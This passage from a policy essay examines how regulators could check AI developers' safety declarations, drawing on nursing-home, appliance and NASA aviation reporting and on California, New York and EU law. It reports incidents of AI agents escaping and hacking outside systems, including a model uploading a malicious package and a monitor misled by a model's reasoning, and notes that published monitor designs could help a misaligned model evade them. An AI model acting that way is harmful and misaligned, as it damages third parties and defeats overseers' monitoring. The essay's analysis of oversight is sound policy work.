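Payroll records suggest a more useful method, checking a declaration against records the company keeps for another purpose. Invoices from outside biologists would show whether they had worked the promised two weeks. Bills for computing time could help officials judge whether a developer had trained a model above California's threshold. Such records can confirm that the work took place, but not whether the testers asked the right questions. The nursing homes' two-week staffing reports resemble an AI test run under unusually favourable conditions, such as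 with every safeguard switched on.

Developers adjust for risk, as New York's hospitals did. xAI, for example, relied on its safeguards to call Grok 4 low-risk despite the model's high virology score. The test score is relatively hard to dispute, but the developer judges how much its safeguards reduce the risk, so a developer that wants a lower risk class will be tempted to overstate their effect. New York could check its adjusted figures against thousands of actual operations and deaths, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for developers' ratings to be checked this way.

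Released AI models can be retested much like refrigerators. Appliance makers test each other's products, and complaints from competitors led to the dispute in which the Energy Department ordered LG to remove the label from some refrigerators. AI developers seldom test their rivals' models this way, perhaps partly because they have no common test with an agreed pass mark. Even a common test would need regular changes, because developers could train their models on it. *Consumer Reports* and the Energy Department's inspector general found that appliance makers could similarly use computer controls to manipulate energy tests.

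There are so few frontier models that a regulator could recheck a few randomly chosen claims about every one. The EU's register of systems declared not high-risk may eventually hold thousands of hiring programs and similar products, so authorities there could draw a random sample of entries every year and ask for the written assessments. They could also register a few invented products, as the American investigators did, to see whether anyone asks a question.

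## When is confidential reporting more accurate than public posting?

A nursing home that publishes a bad figure may lose residents, so it has a reason to make the figure look better than it is. It might be more honest with an official who promised to keep the figure secret. AI laws rely on this idea for some of the most important information, such as the risks of models that a company uses only in-house. Confidentiality gives a company less to lose by being honest, but it also makes problems easier to hide, because journalists and rivals can't question a report they never see. Whether confidential reports are more accurate depends mainly on how severely officials can punish a company for hiding something, and California's fines are too small to make confidential reports reliable on their own.

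### What a company risks by telling the truth

In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California's legislators kept reports of incidents and internal risks confidential on the grounds that publishing them could endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident. This is true of some details. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing exactly how a developer monitors its models may show a hacker, or a misaligned model, how to avoid the monitor. They add that revealing how much computing power a company gives its in-house models could push competitors to speed up their own research.

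Publication can also help people who want to sue. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general argues the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. A company that publishes a note about earlier escapes gives the state evidence for that argument, so keeping the note secret protects the company rather than the public.

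Suppose a developer's test agents have escaped and nobody outside knows. Telling an official would cost the developer *A*, mostly in staff time and extra safeguards. Telling the public would cost it *B*, because some customers would leave. In the symbols of the earlier model of misreporting, the developer does better to be honest with the official if

*pF* > *A*,

and better to be honest in public if

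*p′F* + *qR* > *B*.

Let *A* be $2 million and *B* $30 million. As before, the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a confidential misreport and a 20 per cent chance of discovering a public one. Outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a public misreport, and that exposure would cost the developer $100 million.

| Fine | Average cost of hiding the escape from officials | Honest with officials? | Average cost of hiding it from the public | Honest in public? |
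|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | No | $10.2 million | No |
| $50 million | $5 million | Yes | $20 million | No |
| $150 million | $15 million | Yes | $40 million | Yes |

Confidential reporting is more accurate than public posting when the fine is between $20 million and $100 million. With a smaller fine the developer hides the escape from everyone, and with a larger one it tells everyone. But if outsiders had a 30 per cent chance of exposing the escape, the developer would disclose it publicly even with California's $1 million fine, yet would still hide it from officials if reports were confidential. Confidential reporting therefore works best for events that outsiders would hardly ever discover, and only if officials can impose a large fine or offer something valuable in return.

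### What pilots tell NASA

American aviation offers pilots such a reward. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but it had no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

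In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which can't punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal incompetence.

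NASA also protects the pilot's identity. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name to the pilot as proof of filing, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. NASA explains that its analysts cannot have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA's *Business Rules* prohibit the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

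Reporting grew under these protections, from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA had received more than two million by the end of that year. It can't correct the hazards itself, so it sends alerts to whoever can. It had issued 7,436 of these safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts gave different directions for aircraft circling near the same navigation beacon.

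The number of reports is a poor measure of their accuracy or of how safe flying is. Pilots often file to get the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, written by the pilots' association AOPA for its members. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft. Fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the searchable database. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation encyclopedia, warns against statistical claims based only on how many reports mention a problem.

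Individual reports can be wrong too. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, so a pilot who deliberately took a shortcut has a reason to call it a mistake. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot to clarify a report, but once they remove the name, nobody can ask the pilot more questions. The alert about the charts was reliable because the FAA could compare the charts itself, without having to trust the person who complained.

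The reporting system is therefore useful for finding hazards but not for measuring them or assigning blame. It would suit an AI company's engineers who want to warn other laboratories about a faulty test environment. It would be poorly suited to checking whether a developer put its AI system in the right risk class, because officials would need to keep the evidence and know who it came from.

AI laws have also copied only part of NASA's aviation reporting system. California's SB 53 offers no waiver to a developer that reports an incident, and it lets the state pass the report to other agencies and the federal government. NASA hides who reported an event but publishes many of the events in its database and a monthly newsletter, while California keeps both the reporter and the event secret. Publishing anonymous reports as NASA does would be difficult because there are so few large AI developers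 that readers could often guess which company a report was about.

### What officials receive, and what the public gets instead

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally, but it doesn't specify what the summaries must include. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but it has no duty to review the summaries. It must also limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. A summary could therefore satisfy the law even if no expert read it.

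Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to file but lists no filings. Outsiders can't tell whether every developer has sent its internal-use summaries, or whether the office has questioned any. The yearly digest that the office must produce from January 2027 will cover only incidents, so the public won't get even a count of the summaries.

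There may also be few incident reports. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A digest that reported no critical incidents for 2026 would be accurate but badly misleading.

State officials seem to recognise the problem. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require companies to undergo independent safety testing at every stage of a model's development. Eight days earlier, Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors also urged California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Legislators would have to turn these proposals into law.

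New York's RAISE Act also exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires similar quarterly summaries. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, an incident report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. An official who wants to check that statement will have to ask for more information. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the state's yearly public reports begin in 2028, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

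No yearly report has therefore appeared under either state's law. Until one does, officials in one state could at least notice errors that officials in the other missed. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then see whether a developer had given California and New York different accounts of the same model.

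Europe's AI Office should receive more substantial documents. Charnock and colleagues note that a full model report under the EU code must describe how the developer uses the model, including to build and test other models. Providers must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. But the public has no more insight into how officials use the information. For example, the European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but did not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had two days or two months to respond.

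### What developers could safely publish about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer publish a general report on its internal models and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of the models changes significantly.

| Subject | What they would publish | What they would share in confidence |
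|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on a few public tests; broad differences from released models | Detailed use of computing power; links to unreleased models, until a short delay has passed |
| Use | The kinds of task, such as coding or making training data | Where in the training process the models work, and how independently |
| Safeguards | A general or redacted description | The design of monitoring systems and other details that could expose weaknesses |
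| Governance | A summary of the company's rules | Which employees have access; details of audits |

If developers won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful for accuracy. An employee could contradict a specific claim such as "human experts review 90 per cent of changes", and publishing it would give hackers little help.

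Confidential access can also reveal faults that a published summary would not show. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the full design would have let more experts, but also more attackers, look for faults.

The proposal's weakness is that developers would, for now, decide what to publish and what to report confidentially. A developer that has found its own monitoring inadequate can call the finding a security risk, and may be right. A regulator with both the public and confidential versions could decide which omissions were justified. Charnock and colleagues leave a clearer definition of what should be public to later work.

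### Did publicity stop developers from admitting incidents?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published embarrassing accounts of their own models, although SB 53 did not require most of these accounts. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out an intrusion that Hugging Face had already announced. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It encouraged other laboratories to make similar searches.

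That first account was incomplete and wrong in one important respect. Anthropic corrected it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. While collecting material for METR, staff found records that the first search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic had also described the break-ins as closer to "operational failures", because a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet and the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had ignored strong evidence that they were not in a simulation and had acted recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

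Anthropic blamed both errors on its haste to publish. That is a stronger argument for delay than for permanent secrecy, because a company could tell officials within days and the public a few weeks later, once it understood what had happened. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can test its new interpretation, and has agreed to let METR question staff and examine records beyond those of the incidents. If the same mistakes had been in a confidential report to a state office, they might not have been corrected.

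Some people saw Anthropic's admissions as advertising, and a company does gain something from showing that its models are formidable hackers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase of Anthropic's message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But Anthropic also made admissions that few customers would find attractive. It wrote in September that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated.

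These accounts show that developers can be candid in public, but outsiders prompted much of that candour. Hugging Face found the July attack, and reporters forced OpenAI's admission about the German wiki. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute discovered in its own tests and reported on 4 August. Anthropic found its first three cases itself, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

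Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported on 2 October that OpenAI was disclosing more misbehaviour by its agents while the state investigated it. The company still told the attorney general about far more cases than it told the public. That difference fits the argument for confidential reporting, but OpenAI gave the higher figure to an investigator, not in a routine filing. This evidence also omits any company that found an incident and told nobody.

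### Can a state make a company publish its opinion?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what a state can force a company to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large social media companies to submit reports, which the state would publish, on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

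Courts are more willing to let states require disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product. "We ran seven tests" fits that description, but "this model presents a low risk of catastrophe" is closer to an opinion, so a developer could argue that a state may not force it to publish a risk classification. The state could reply that the classification describes the developer's own product, as a safety warning does, and that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own scale.

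A court could still strike down such a law even if the report were confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the month before the X case, the same court ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though those assessments would have gone only to the state.

The main AI case so far, xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, concerns facts about training data. In March 2026, at the first stage of the case, a judge refused to suspend the law and criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which may have to decide how the First Amendment applies to such disclosures, according to Lawfare. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia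 University, supports California and argued in a brief filed in July that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

California's training-data law requires facts such as the approximate size of a dataset, so a court victory for California would not settle whether a state can require a risk classification, which is a judgement. Legislators who want a law that is safer from legal challenge could require more facts and fewer judgements. This would also make false declarations easier to expose.

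### Publish the reasons, file the evidence

A law can require developers to publish part of a declaration and report the rest confidentially. Suppose a developer publishes this statement: "We place this model in the second of our four levels for biological weapons. It stayed below our threshold on all seven tests we ran, and two outside biologists spent ten days trying to get dangerous help from it." The developer files the test questions, the model's answers, every score and the biologists' notes with the state. An attacker learns very little from the published statement, but the developer has made several claims that the filed evidence could disprove.

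New York nearly adopted a similar arrangement. Before the 2026 amendments, the RAISE Act would have let officials obtain a developer's unredacted safety plan and shown the public a redacted summary of a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The EU's amended register does almost the reverse, publishing a legal label without the reasons for it.

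| Checker | With the published statement | With the filed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and campaign groups | Compare the seven tests and ten days with the developer's framework and earlier reports | No access, but can ask officials to examine a particular claim |
| Rivals | Run similar tests on the released model and dispute its level | No access |
| Employees | Notice that the biologists had only four days | Tell the state which document is false or missing |
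| Auditors | Judge whether the reasons support the classification | Repeat a random sample of the tests |
| Regulators | Look for contradictions and follow up complaints | Count the tests, read the answers and prove a mismatch |

The public would still have to trust officials to read the filings. The office could reduce this problem by reporting on its own work without releasing any evidence. It might write that it had received 40 filings, examined ten chosen at random and found two that did not match the published statements. Readers could then roughly estimate the error rate among the other 30, and developers would know that the office was checking filings.
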